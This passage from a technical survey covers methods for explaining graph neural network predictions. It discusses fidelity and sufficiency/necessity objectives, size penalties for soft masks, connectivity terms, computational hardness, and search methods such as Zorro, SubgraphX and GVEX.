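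In all these cases, either a classifier trained with the explainer learns the code or the statistics behind H(Y | S) reflect it. A GNN whose weights were fixed beforehand cannot learn it. If the explainer returns a carbon–carbon bond, the penalty depends on what the GNN predicts for that bond alone, and there is no reason for this prediction to be "mutagenic". Huang and colleagues therefore replace H(Y | S) with the cross-entropy of the fixed model's prediction on S. They point out that GNNExplainer already used this penalty, but for computational reasons. Ying and colleagues' entropy also comes from running the fixed model on S, so signalling is not a problem, but the entropy can be low when the model is confident in the wrong class.

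Jethani and colleagues note that scoring an explanation through the fixed model gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Its output on a subgraph may be little more than a default, and an explanation can score well only because that default happens to match the prediction.

### What stands in for the removed part

*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a graph of four nodes, v1 to v4, each with one feature between −2 and 3. The model predicts class 1 for v1, which is the prediction to explain, if the four values add up to at least zero. If zeros replace the values outside the explanation, the empty explanation is valid, meaning that the model still predicts class 1, because the sum is exactly zero. But the prediction flips if v2 is −1 and the others stay at zero. The explanation {v1, v3} is also valid with zeros, but the prediction flips if v2 is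 0 and v4 is −2.

Funke and colleagues therefore fill the missing values at random and define the RDT-fidelity of an explanation as

F(S) = the probability that the model predicts the same class when S keeps its true values and random values replace the rest

RDT stands for rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a signal can be compressed without distorting it too much. Zorro, a greedy method, fills in each missing value with one drawn from the values the same feature takes elsewhere in the dataset, and uses 100 draws to estimate the probability that the predicted label stays the same. It looks for a small explanation whose fidelity exceeds 0.85 or 0.98, so it reverses the problem by minimising size under a limit on how often the label may change.

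Random filling does not reduce the empty explanation's score to zero. Suppose the values in the four-node example are whole numbers from −2 to 3, all equally likely. The sum is then at least zero in 76% of draws, so the empty explanation has a fidelity of 0.76. Keeping one node with the value 3 raises this to 0.95. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the empty explanation's score for comparison.

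Funke and colleagues measured both on three citation graphs, with four types of GNN and 300 nodes per combination. Under zero filling, the empty explanation was valid for between 8% and 50% of the nodes. The share was highest on PubMed, which has only three classes, and lower on Cora and CiteSeer, which have seven and six. This is probably because a GNN that receives only zeros predicts the same class for almost every node, so the empty explanation is valid for the nodes that the GNN had already assigned to that class. Two methods that rank features by gradients did only slightly better than the empty explanation. GNNExplainer's explanations for one standard GNN on Cora were valid for 89% of nodes under zero filling, but their average fidelity under random filling was 0.71.

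Applying the same idea to edges reverses a result in the four-edge example. When the removed edges are simply absent, {a} is the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. If each removed edge is instead present with probability one half, {a} keeps the label in five cases out of eight, because the score drops to a tie when d is present and at least one of b and c is missing. {b, c} keeps the label in every case, as the score never falls below 0.2. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that an explanation has the highest possible degree of sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, a minimal subgraph that guarantees the label whichever other parts of the graph are present. {b, c} is the only prime implicant in the four-edge model.

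Averaging predictions before comparing them with the original can hide instability. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features ε-sufficient if the average prediction, over random values for the rest, is within ε of the original. If the original prediction is 0.9, predictions that swing between 0.8 and 1.0 can still average exactly 0.9. RDT-fidelity checks each random draw separately, but only for whether the predicted label stays the same.

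In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) replace the removed part of the graph with the corresponding part of another graph. They find that measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, since an explanation can be highly faithful by one and unfaithful by another.

Di Mauro and colleagues show that an edge can be left out in two ways. One is to delete the edge and let the GNN recalculate everything that depends on it, such as the number of neighbours. The other is to keep the edge but set its message to zero. When a GNN averages the messages from a node's three neighbours, leaving out two of the edges gives the remaining message a weight of 1 if those edges are deleted, but 1/3 if their messages are set to zero.

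The options give identical results when a GNN adds up its messages without weighting them by the number of neighbours or by attention (weights the model calculates for each neighbour). Otherwise they can differ considerably. On a small graph with untrained models, Di Mauro and colleagues found differences of up to 0.605 in a class score for a graph convolutional network and 0.715 for an attention-based one. GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric silences messages, so someone who checks its explanation by deleting edges is using a different f(S) from the one the explainer optimised.

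### Sufficiency and necessity

Every penalty so far measures sufficiency, which is how well the subgraph preserves the prediction by itself. Necessity is how much the prediction changes when the subgraph is removed. *xAI-Drop* (2024) measures both using the KL distance from the original output. For a good explanation, the distance to the output on S should be small (sufficiency), and the distance to the output on G without S should be large (necessity).

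In the four-edge model, the original probability is 0.900, and the two tests give:

| Subgraph S | Probability on S alone | Probability after removing S |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| {b, c} | 0.769 | 0.500 |
| {a, b} | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.961 | 0.119 |

Adding edge b to {a} leaves sufficiency unchanged but makes a large difference to necessity, so under an objective that tests only sufficiency, b makes the subgraph larger without improving its score.

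When a graph contains redundant evidence, a subgraph can be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a graph contains any edge. A single edge is then a perfectly sufficient explanation, but removing it from a larger graph doesn't change the output if other edges remain. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* combines the degrees of sufficiency and necessity in a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. It proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraphs that preserve the label have a combined score of zero.

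*PowerGraph* (2024) is a dataset in which GNNs predict the effects of cascading failures in power grids. The correct explanation of a prediction is the set of lines that tripped. These lines should be necessary for the prediction, but they do not form a power grid by themselves, so the model's output on them alone means little. PowerGraph therefore tests explanations only by removing them from the graph. The standard objective, which minimises the loss on the explanation subgraph S, would be a poor fit for this task.

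Tan and colleagues use two terms from the theory of causation to summarise how well explanation methods, including their own CF², perform over a dataset. The probability of sufficiency is the share of explanations that keep the predicted label by themselves, and the probability of necessity is the share whose removal changes it. Both can be high even if some explanations pass only one of the two tests.

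Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, aim to maximise the joint probability that an explanation preserves the label when present and changes it when absent. They argue that this probability generally cannot be identified exactly, so they maximise a lower bound, which is the sum of the two separate probabilities minus one, or zero if that is negative. If the label survives in 80% of trials with the explanation and changes in 70% of trials without it, the joint probability is at least 50% and at most 70%. The bound is exact if the explanation never does the reverse, changing the label when present and preserving it when absent. Edge d in the four-edge model does the reverse, because the prediction changes when only d is kept and stays the same when d is removed.

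## The size function: what counts as small

None of these performance penalties reliably keeps an explanation small, because keeping an irrelevant edge does not change the penalty. Suppose the four-edge example gains 16 more edges that have no effect on the score. The subgraph {a, b, c} still has the lowest cross-entropy, 0.040, but it now ties with every subgraph that adds any of the extra edges to it. In total, 65,536 subgraphs tie, with between 3 and 19 edges. Adding a size term with even a tiny weight breaks the tie in favour of the smallest, {a, b, c}.

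### Edges, nodes and features

The simplest size functions count edges or nodes, and they can rank subgraphs differently. A house has five nodes and six edges, while a path of five edges has six nodes, so a limit of five nodes allows the house but not the path, and a limit of five edges does the opposite. Ying and colleagues describe their budget in both units, so it could be either limit. When size is the number of nodes, extra edges among the chosen nodes don't increase it, which favours dense subgraphs. For a connected subgraph without cycles, the choice hardly matters, because it always has one more node than edges.

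Features need a separate count. Ying and colleagues select features for all the nodes in an explanation at once and allow at most five. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* offers this option, but it can also mask whole nodes or individual entries of the feature matrix. If an explanation has four nodes and two features, the count is two when features are selected for all nodes at once and eight when individual entries are counted. Edges and features also have no natural common unit of size, so the penalised form needs two size weights, such as the λE and λF that Lee and Mitrai use for their reactor model.

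### Measuring a soft mask

Most explainers use soft masks, which give each edge a weight between 0 and 1. A soft mask has no definite number of edges, so its size has to be measured in other ways.

To compare them, let the four edges of the example form a small tree around a node v, whose label the model predicts. Edges a, b and d join v to the nodes t, u and x, and edge c joins u to w. Information from w can reach v only through c and then b, which is one reason two edges might help only in combination. Each node has ten features, and the explanation keeps two of them. The soft mask in the table assigns 0.9 to a, 0.8 to b and c, and 0.1 to d.

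| Size function | Formula | {a, b, c} | Soft mask | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | number of edges | 3 | – | 4 |
| Nodes | number of nodes on those edges | 4 | – | 5 |
| Features | number of features | 2 | – | 10 |
| Expected number of edges | Σ p | 3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Sum of mask values (L1) | Σ m | 3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Entropy of the normalised mask | −Σ q ln q, where q = m / Σ m | 1.099 | 1.218 | 1.386 |
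| Information bound | Σ [p ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.3)] | 2.274 | 0.962 | 1.427 |

If we treat each mask value as the probability that its edge is present, the expected number of edges is the sum of the mask values, because an edge with probability p adds p to the expected count. A low sum can still include many edges. For example, 26 edges with mask values of 0.1 sum to only 2.6.

Papers sometimes describe the sum of mask values imprecisely. Explainers usually store an unbounded number for each edge and convert it to a mask value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5. Ying and colleagues say they add up the mask parameters. If they mean the unbounded numbers, the penalty could decrease without limit. Luo and colleagues describe their penalty as the sum of the absolute values of the unbounded numbers. Taken literally, this penalty would pull every mask value towards 0.5 instead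 of 0. PyTorch Geometric converts the numbers to mask values before adding them up, which gives the L1 measure in the table.

Funke and colleagues divide each mask value by the total to get a probability distribution, and call the entropy of that distribution the "effective explanation size". A hard mask that keeps k edges has an entropy of ln k, so this measure ranks hard masks as counting does. It also applies to soft masks. The one in the table has the same entropy as about 3.4 equally weighted edges. But the entropy depends only on the proportions between the values, so a mask with all four edges at 0.01 scores 1.386, the same as the whole graph, although its sum is only 0.04. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing finished masks than to shrinking them during optimisation. It differs from the entropy term that many explainers apply to each mask value separately to push it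 towards 0 or 1.

### Information as a measure of size

Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, object that counting edges ignores the information in node and edge features. The information bottleneck approach instead limits the mutual information I(S, G) between the subgraph and the graph. Mutual information depends on a distribution of graphs, so one graph is not enough to calculate it.

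If an explainer always gives the same explanation for the same graph, I(S, G) is the entropy of the explanations across the dataset. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, note that minimising it tends to produce small subgraphs, because there are fewer small subgraphs than large ones. But larger subgraphs can have lower mutual information. An explainer that returns {a, b, c} for every graph has zero mutual information, while one that returns {a} for half of the graphs and {b, c} for the other half has 0.693 nats. An explainer that indicates the label with one of two fixed subgraphs also has at most 0.693 nats, however large the two are. The edge limit that Huang and colleagues add to their objective at least rules out very large subgraphs of this kind.

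Miao and colleagues' own method, GSAT, is a self-explainable GNN. Its explainer gives each edge a probability p of being included in the random subgraph that its classifier receives. The exact mutual information is intractable, so GSAT minimises an upper bound on it, which is the last formula in the table plus a constant. The 0.7 is the default value of the setting r.

This bound is a strange measure of size because it is lower for the whole graph than for {a, b, c}. Keeping an edge for certain adds 0.357 to the bound, dropping it for certain adds 1.204, and leaving its probability at 0.7 adds nothing. GSAT avoids the problem by raising p towards 1 for the edges that matter and leaving the others near 0.7 instead of dropping them. If a, b and c have probability 1 and d stays at 0.7, the bound is 1.070, compared with 1.427 when all four edges are kept for certain. With unselected edges left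 at 0.7, each selected edge adds a fixed amount, much as it does under an ordinary size penalty.

With r close to 0, dropping an edge would add almost nothing to the bound, which would then behave like an edge count. Miao and colleagues found that explanations often became worse or more variable when r was that low, and that r between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best. On Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset in which irrelevant parts of the graph correlate with the label during training, they also tried replacing the bound with an L1 penalty. The bound did consistently better, even after they searched for the best L1 weight.

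The score was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge, so 50% is no better than guessing. On one version of the dataset, removing the information term lowered GSAT's AUC from 74.1% to 65.9%. Keeping the term but using fixed edge weights instead of random subgraphs lowered it to 55.8%. Much of GSAT's advantage therefore seems to come from training the classifier on random subgraphs, which isn't possible when the task is to explain a model whose parameters are fixed.

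### Connectivity

Users may also want an explanation to be connected. When the prediction is for a single node, a size penalty largely ensures this. In the tree above, edge c cannot affect v without b, so {a, c} has the same loss as {a} but a larger penalty. A rule that always keeps K edges can keep disconnected ones, so Ying and colleagues add a final step that keeps only the connected piece containing the node.

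In graph classification, neither a size penalty nor an information limit favours connected subgraphs. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) notes that minimising the mutual information can produce scattered pieces. Ying and colleagues impose connectivity here by keeping the largest connected piece, which they recommend for chemistry, where the explanation should be a single functional group.

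Luo and colleagues propose a term in the loss instead. For two edges that share a node and have mask values m₁ and m₂, the penalty is

−[(1 − m₁) ln(1 − m₂) + m₁ ln m₂]

The term equals 2.08 for values of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.33 for two values of 0.9. It is 0.69 for two values of 0.5, even though they are equal, so it also pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. *GNNInterpreter* penalises only the difference between the two values by using the KL divergence, which is zero whenever they match.

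Neither version tests whether the subgraph is connected. Both penalise places where a kept edge meets a dropped one, and most connected subgraphs also have such places. In the tree, {a} has two, because a meets both b and d at v. The useless subgraph {c} has only one, where c meets b.

There is little evidence that the term helps. Luo and colleagues tested it on one prediction in a version of BA-Shapes with extra random edges, where it tended to produce a connected explanation. Even without the term, the explainer's edges lay inside motifs. They left the term out of their main experiments, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that its benefit is marginal on more complicated datasets.

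Requiring an explanation to be connected can also rule out the correct one. In an example from Miao and colleagues, graphs of one class contain three separate houses and graphs of the other contain two. An explanation has to show how many houses there are, but the largest connected piece might be a single house in both classes. Requiring connectivity makes sense only if there is independent reason to think that the model relies on a single connected piece.

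### Choosing the budget and the size weight

Luo and colleagues set K as Ying and colleagues do, from the motif size or at 10, so neither group derives it from the model under study. The appendix to Ying and colleagues' paper also changes K from a maximum to a minimum. Their procedure looks for the highest cut-off at which the connected explanation has at least K edges or nodes, and it includes all tied edges. If K is six edges and the highest-scoring edges form two separate pieces of three edges each, the cut-off must fall until the pieces join or one of them reaches six edges.

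*GraphXAIN* (2024), which uses a language model to turn subgraph explanations into text, limits what it shows to seven nodes and seven features, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on how many pieces of information people can handle. But with seven features for each of seven nodes, a reader could still face 49 values, as well as the edges.

Chen, Amara and colleagues include only explanations with fewer than 20 edges when they compare how well methods preserve predictions. Twenty edges is a third of an average graph in their version of MUTAG, but under 4% of one in MNIST-75sp, which represents handwritten digits as graphs. They consider a single limit problematic for graphs of different sizes and note that some methods set the limit as a fraction of the graph instead. However, a fractional limit rises with the size of the graph even when the explanation does not. A nitro group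 has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in any molecule, but a 10% limit allows two bonds in a molecule with 20 and ten in a molecule with 100.

Software for GNNExplainer uses a size weight during optimisation. PyTorch Geometric uses the original paper's value of 0.005, while DIG, another GNN library, uses 0.001. Luo and colleagues use 0.05 for their method. All three values are well below 0.137, so with any of them the explainer would return {a, b, c} in the four-edge example if it found the best hard mask.

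Both libraries add up the mask values, so the total penalty grows with the graph. If every mask value is 0.5, the totals are:

| Edges | PyTorch Geometric (0.005) | DIG (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

For comparison, a model evenly split between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.693. PyTorch Geometric's size term is therefore much smaller than the performance penalty on the 20-edge graph and much larger than it on the 1,000-edge graph.

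The penalty per edge is still the same in both graphs. The growing total causes trouble mainly when the evidence is spread over many edges. Suppose that all the edges together lower the loss by 1, in equal shares. With 20 edges, each lowers the loss by 0.05, which is more than its penalty of 0.005. With 1,000 edges, each lowers it by only 0.001, so the best solution is to drop them all. Averaging the mask values instead of summing them would keep the total from growing, but the penalty per edge would then fall as the graph grew.

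According to PyTorch Geometric's documentation, users should adjust the weight to the average number of neighbours per node. The documentation also describes the weight as multiplying the number of nodes, but the code sums edge values. The default penalty is too weak to have much effect on small graphs, so the final size depends mainly on how the user converts the soft mask into a hard one. DIG has a separate sparsity setting for that step, which defaults to 0.7.

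Luo and colleagues found that their method performed competitively on most artificial datasets without any size penalty. They measured performance by AUC, which depends only on how the edges are ranked, so this result is weak evidence of whether a given penalty weight produces explanations of the right size.

They also propose a penalty for users with a fixed budget B. The penalty is zero when the mask values sum to at most B, and otherwise equals the excess over B. With B = 2 and a penalty weight above 0.223, the best hard mask in the four-edge example is {b, c}, which no ordinary size penalty can select. *GNNInterpreter* uses a budget penalty because its explanations of whole classes could otherwise grow indefinitely by repeating the same pattern.

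### When correct explanations differ in size

A fixed K works best if all the correct explanations are about the same size. Miao and colleagues point out that the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a hydrocarbon group with ten carbons. A K that fits the chlorine is too small to include the whole hydrocarbon group, while one large enough for that group would add irrelevant bonds around the chlorine.

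Similar difficulties arise with two motifs, such as a house, which has six edges, and a 3-by-3 grid, which has 12. If the prediction requires both, K must be at least 18. If either is enough and a graph contains both, the smallest adequate subgraph is always the house, even if the model relies on the grid just as much.

GNNExplainer does poorly on data where the correct explanations vary in size, but the size limit is probably not the main cause. On MNIST-75sp, one such dataset, Miao and colleagues report an AUC of 59.0% for GNNExplainer and 83.4% for GSAT. The gap is wider on BA-2motifs, where the motifs all have five or six edges, with 67.4% for GNNExplainer and 98.7% for GSAT.

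*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested explainers on two datasets that contain both houses and grids. GNNExplainer had an AUC of about 53% on each, but it did no better on one of the single-motif datasets (50.7%). PGExplainer, Luo and colleagues' method, scored 10.4% and 3.1%. Scores that far below 50% mean it consistently ranked the motif edges below the others, so reversing its ranking on the second dataset would have given about 97%. AUC does not depend on the budget K, so a better choice of K would not have improved any of these scores. Another post-hoc method, MAGE, scored above 99.9% on both datasets.

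Replacing the size limit with an information limit still requires assumptions. Miao and colleagues prove that the correct subgraph is optimal under their information objective, but only if each label corresponds to exactly one subgraph, apart from noise. Two motifs with the same label violate that condition. Xin and colleagues prove a similar result for TopInG, a self-explainable GNN. Their proof allows the correct subgraph to vary within a class, but assumes that it contains no superfluous edges and makes up less than half of the graph.

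## Searching subgraphs directly, and why it is expensive

The most direct method is to run the model on every subgraph within the budget and keep the best one. The four-edge example needed 16 runs. A graph with 50 edges has about 1.1 × 10^15 subsets of edges, of which about 10^10 contain exactly 10 edges. At 1,000 runs per second, it would take about four months to test every subset of 10 edges and about 36,000 years to test every subset of any size.

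Restricting the search to connected subgraphs shrinks it for some graphs but not others. If the 50 edges form a single path, only 41 connected subgraphs have 10 edges. If all 50 edges meet at one node, every subset of them is connected, so the count stays at 10^10.

Some computation graphs are small enough to search completely. Among the 300 Cora nodes that Funke and colleagues explained, the median computation graph has 19 nodes. If the explanation must include the node being explained, there are 2^18 = 262,144 sets of nodes to try, and trying them all takes under five minutes at the same speed. In their graph of Amazon products, the median computation graph has 708 nodes.

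### What the hardness results cover

Several groups report that explaining a graph model is NP-hard, but each result concerns a particular objective. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows at most as some power of the input size.

Funke and colleagues state that optimising RDT-fidelity, which measures how often the prediction stays the same under random changes outside the explanation, is NP-hard. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs*, study belief propagation, which computes probabilities in a graph of linked variables by passing messages along the edges. Their method, GraphExp, looks for a small tree on which one variable's probabilities stay nearly the same. They say in the abstract that they prove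 NP-hardness, but in the text they argue by analogy with exhaustive feature selection. Even a full proof would apply to belief propagation rather than to a trained GNN.

The strongest hardness result comes from *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method called GVEX. GVEX returns a "view", which consists of explanation subgraphs for all the graphs in a class and a set of small patterns that cover every node in those subgraphs. The paper proves that finding the best view is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. Much of this difficulty comes from the patterns, since even checking whether a pattern occurs in a graph is NP-hard. The problem stays NP-hard when the graphs have no edges, because the coverage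 requirement is hard by itself.

The standard problem is not hard for every GNN. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the score, sorting the edges by that amount solves it. The difficulty can also depend on how size is measured. For example, if every node has the feature 1 and a one-layer GNN sums the features of each node's neighbours, then adds up these sums, the score is twice the number of edges. Any K edges are then optimal under a budget of K edges, but under a budget of K nodes, the best explanation is the K nodes with the most edges among them. Finding those nodes is NP-hard, because it would show whether the graph contains K nodes that are all linked to each other, which is the clique problem.

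### Greedy search and submodularity

Greedy search starts with the empty subgraph and repeatedly adds whichever edge lowers the loss most. Choosing 10 edges out of 50 takes 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 runs. This shortcut comes with a guarantee if the benefit of each edge shrinks as the subgraph grows. Let g(S) be the reduction in loss that S achieves compared with the empty subgraph. The function g is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and edge e is outside B,

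g(A ∪ {e}) − g(A) ≥ g(B ∪ {e}) − g(B)

The function g is monotone if adding an edge never lowers its value. When g has both properties, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best reduction possible within the budget.

The four-edge example has neither property. Edge d raises the loss, so g is not monotone. Adding c to {a} does not lower the loss, but adding c to {a, b} lowers it from 0.313 to 0.040, so the benefit of c grows as the set grows. Greedy search first takes a. At the second step neither b nor c helps, so it either stops at {a} or picks one of them arbitrarily, and it misses {b, c}. If it continues to a third edge, it reaches {a, b, c}, the best subgraph of that size.

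The damage is slight here because {a} achieves 95% of the reduction that {b, c} does. It can be total with the six-edge ring model, because no edge helps until the other five are present.

Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that their objective is neither submodular nor monotone, using a graph where a variable X has two neighbours, Y and Z, that shift its probability in opposite directions. The probability that X takes its first value is 0.50 with neither neighbour, 0.79 with Y alone, 0.11 with Z alone and 0.32 in the full graph. Adding either neighbour alone therefore makes the approximation worse, but adding both makes it exact.

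Their remedy is beam search, which keeps several of the best subgraphs at each size instead of one. In the four-edge example, a beam of two keeps {a} and either {b} or {c} after the first step, then finds {b, c} at the second. But beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best subgraph either. If the graph also contains 16 irrelevant edges, they tie with b and c for second place. With ties broken at random, the beam then keeps b or c only one time in nine.

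### Changing the objective to obtain a guarantee

GVEX gets its guarantee by maximising a score based on influence and similarity instead of performance. The score of a set of nodes is the number of nodes they influence, plus a weighted count of the nodes whose final representations are similar to those of the influenced nodes. One node influences another if changing its input features has a large enough effect on the other's final representation, compared with the effects of other nodes. Both counts are monotone and submodular because each node counts only once, however many members of the set cover it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues prove that their greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible score. A faster version that processes nodes one at a time achieves at least a quarter of the best score for the nodes processed so far.

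The guarantee therefore does not cover the performance penalty. Influence also ignores direction, so a node can score highly by counting against the predicted class, as edge d does. GVEX uses the prediction only to test whether a node can be added: the enlarged subgraph must keep the label by itself, and removing that subgraph must change the label. In the published pseudocode, this test applies from the first node onwards. The same rule for edges could not start on the four-edge example, because no single edge passes both parts of the test.

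Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a similar score in *SliceGX* to explain what a GNN has computed at each layer. They prove that their problem is NP-hard by a reduction from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. SliceGX selects nodes greedily in pairs, adds any nodes needed to connect them, and only then tests the prediction. The subgraph passes if it keeps the label or its removal changes the label. If it fails, SliceGX swaps low-scoring nodes for others. If every swap fails, it returns the whole neighbourhood, which keeps the label but explains almost nothing.

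The method nevertheless did well when Yu and colleagues tested it. On Cora, keeping only the explanation lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.053 on average, compared with 0.100 for the tree-search method SubgraphX and 0.817 for GNNExplainer. It also ran 6 to 55 times faster than the competing methods. But the tests used a generous size limit of 5% of all nodes in the dataset, which is 135 nodes on Cora, and connecting nodes did not count towards it. The two-layer computation graphs in Funke and colleagues' sample averaged 41 nodes. Those in SliceGX's three-layer tests would be larger, but the limit may still have excluded few nodes in many cases.

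### Zorro: greedy selection under random noise

Zorro keeps the performance measure and uses greedy search, although this may fail. It selects both nodes and features, but it cannot evaluate the first choice in isolation, because a node without features gives the model no information, and neither does a feature without nodes. Zorro therefore scores each node with all features available and each feature with all nodes available, then starts with the highest scorer. In each later round, it tests the ten best-ranked remaining nodes and the ten best-ranked remaining features, and adds whichever gives the highest fidelity. It stops once fidelity passes a threshold.

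On Cora, with 1,433 features, about 41 nodes per computation graph and 100 random fillings per test, the initial ranking takes roughly 147,000 runs of the model and each later round about 2,000. Testing all the remaining candidates in every round would take far more runs, and Funke and colleagues found that it gave equal or worse results. They attribute this to cases where no single addition raises fidelity, as with b and c. The initial ranking helps when a feature matters only alongside a particular node, because every node is present when Zorro scores the features, but it does not help when two nodes matter only together.

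For a standard graph convolutional network on Cora, Zorro with a threshold of 0.85 reached an average fidelity of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for GNNExplainer. Its explanations were also much smaller, equivalent by the entropy measure of size to about seven equally weighted features and four nodes. GNNExplainer's were equivalent to 12 nodes and nearly all 1,433 features, so its feature mask barely distinguished between features. Keeping only the top half of each GNNExplainer mask raised its fidelity to 0.86 but still left over 700 features.

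Funke and colleagues also compared methods on an artificial graph with planted house-shaped subgraphs. Precision in the table is the share of returned nodes that belong to the correct house.

| Method | Seconds per explanation | Precision | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | 7.06 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 15.26 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
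| SubgraphX | 4,895 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Zorro has an advantage on precision because it can stop early. At the lower threshold, its explanations were equivalent to about two nodes, while the gradient method and GNNExplainer had to return five. Zorro also has an advantage on fidelity because it optimises for it. Simple gradients came close to Zorro's precision in less than a hundredth of the time, although they did poorly on the citation graphs.

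### SubgraphX: tree search with Shapley values

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced SubgraphX in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so every candidate is connected.

Monte Carlo tree search decides which node to remove. This technique, best known from game-playing programs, makes repeated descents through a tree of choices and uses earlier results to guide later ones. At each point SubgraphX takes the removal with the highest value of

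Q + λ R √N / (1 + C)

Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier descents reached through this removal, and R is the score of the subgraph left by the removal. C is the number of times the search has chosen this removal, and N is the total count for all removals at that point. The constant λ is a search setting, unrelated to the size weight. The second term favours rarely tried removals. After 20 descents, SubgraphX returns the best-scoring final subgraph.

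The score is a Shapley value that treats the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. SubgraphX estimates it by drawing 100 random sets of the nearby nodes. For each set, it runs the model once with the subgraph and once without it, setting the features of all absent nodes to zero. It then averages the differences in predicted probability over the 100 sets, so one score takes 200 runs. With up to 12 possible removals at each step, reducing a 25-node molecule to 10 nodes can take 36,000 runs in the first descent alone.

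Yuan and colleagues chose this score over the prediction on the subgraph itself because it captures interactions with the rest of the graph. The score can also change which subgraph is selected. If the edges of the four-edge example are the players, {a, b} has a Shapley value of 0.593 and {b, c} only 0.410. Adding b to random sets that already contain c raises the value of {a, b}, so {a, b} is selected even though its loss is no lower than that of {a} alone. Perfect tree search with this score would still not solve the original optimisation problem.

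On 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer took 16. The exact Shapley calculation took over ten hours. Removing SubgraphX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's. This test measures how necessary the explanation is for the prediction, which suits SubgraphX's Shapley score better than GNNExplainer's objective.

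Running time also depends on which nodes the search considers removing. In another test on 50 molecules, considering only the 12 nodes with the most neighbours took 22 seconds and lowered the probability by 0.61, compared with 107 seconds and 0.66 for the 12 with the fewest. Running time grows steeply on larger inputs. SubgraphX needed over an hour per node on Funke and colleagues' artificial graph, and in Yu and colleagues' tests it did not finish within 24 hours on two of the six datasets.

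### Ranking once and scanning the sizes

EiG-Search avoids most of this computation by ranking the edges once and then comparing the subgraphs made of the top edge, the top two, the top three and so on. Suppose we rank the edges in the four-edge example by how far the score falls when each one is deleted from the whole graph. The falls are 2.2 for b and for c, 2 for a and −1 for d. The subgraphs compared then include {b, c} and {a, b, c}, the best subgraphs of two and three edges. They don't include {a}, the best subgraph of one edge, because a single ranking produces only nested subgraphs and {b, c} does not contain a.

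With this ranking, a graph of 50 edges needs about 100 runs. However, deletion is a poor measure of importance when evidence is redundant. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, deleting one bond barely changes the output, so the bonds that matter may rank no higher than the others.

### Returning several trade-offs

Each method described so far returns one subgraph for one setting of the objective. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) instead returns up to k subgraphs that represent the Pareto-optimal trade-offs among several measures, which in the experiments are sufficiency, necessity and size. The set can include a subgraph like {b, c}, which no weighted sum of loss and size would select.

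Choosing the k representatives is itself NP-hard with three measures, even when there are few enough subgraphs to list them all, so Qiu and colleagues use an approximate search. It starts with the full neighbourhood and removes edges from the outermost ring inwards. It tests whether each remaining subgraph keeps the label or whether removing that subgraph changes the label. A subgraph that passes either test can replace one of the current k if the swap sufficiently increases the number of other candidates that the set beats on the chosen measures. The final set beats at least a quarter as many candidates as the best possible set would.

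That guarantee covers only the subgraphs the search has examined. In the tree version of the four-edge example, c is the only edge in the outer ring. According to the published pseudocode, the search drops the whole outer ring before it starts removing inner edges, so it would never examine {b, c} or {a, b, c}, which both keep c while dropping an inner edge. Qiu and colleagues also tested a variant that adds edges instead of removing them, and it performed about as well.

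On Cora, the skyline explanations' average over the three measures was 1.34 times GNNExplainer's. The search was about twice as fast across the datasets. A reader who wants one explanation must still choose among as many as ten.

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, let the user make that choice in advance by setting weights for fidelity, interpretability and stability under a limit on the number of edges. Fidelity combines sufficiency and necessity. Interpretability measures how well the subgraph matches motifs from a user-supplied library, favouring those typical of the predicted class. Stability measures how closely the subgraph resembles explanations of slightly altered versions of the graph. The method first runs a tree search for fidelity and interpretability on the original graph and on each altered version.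 A second search on the original graph then adds stability to the objective.

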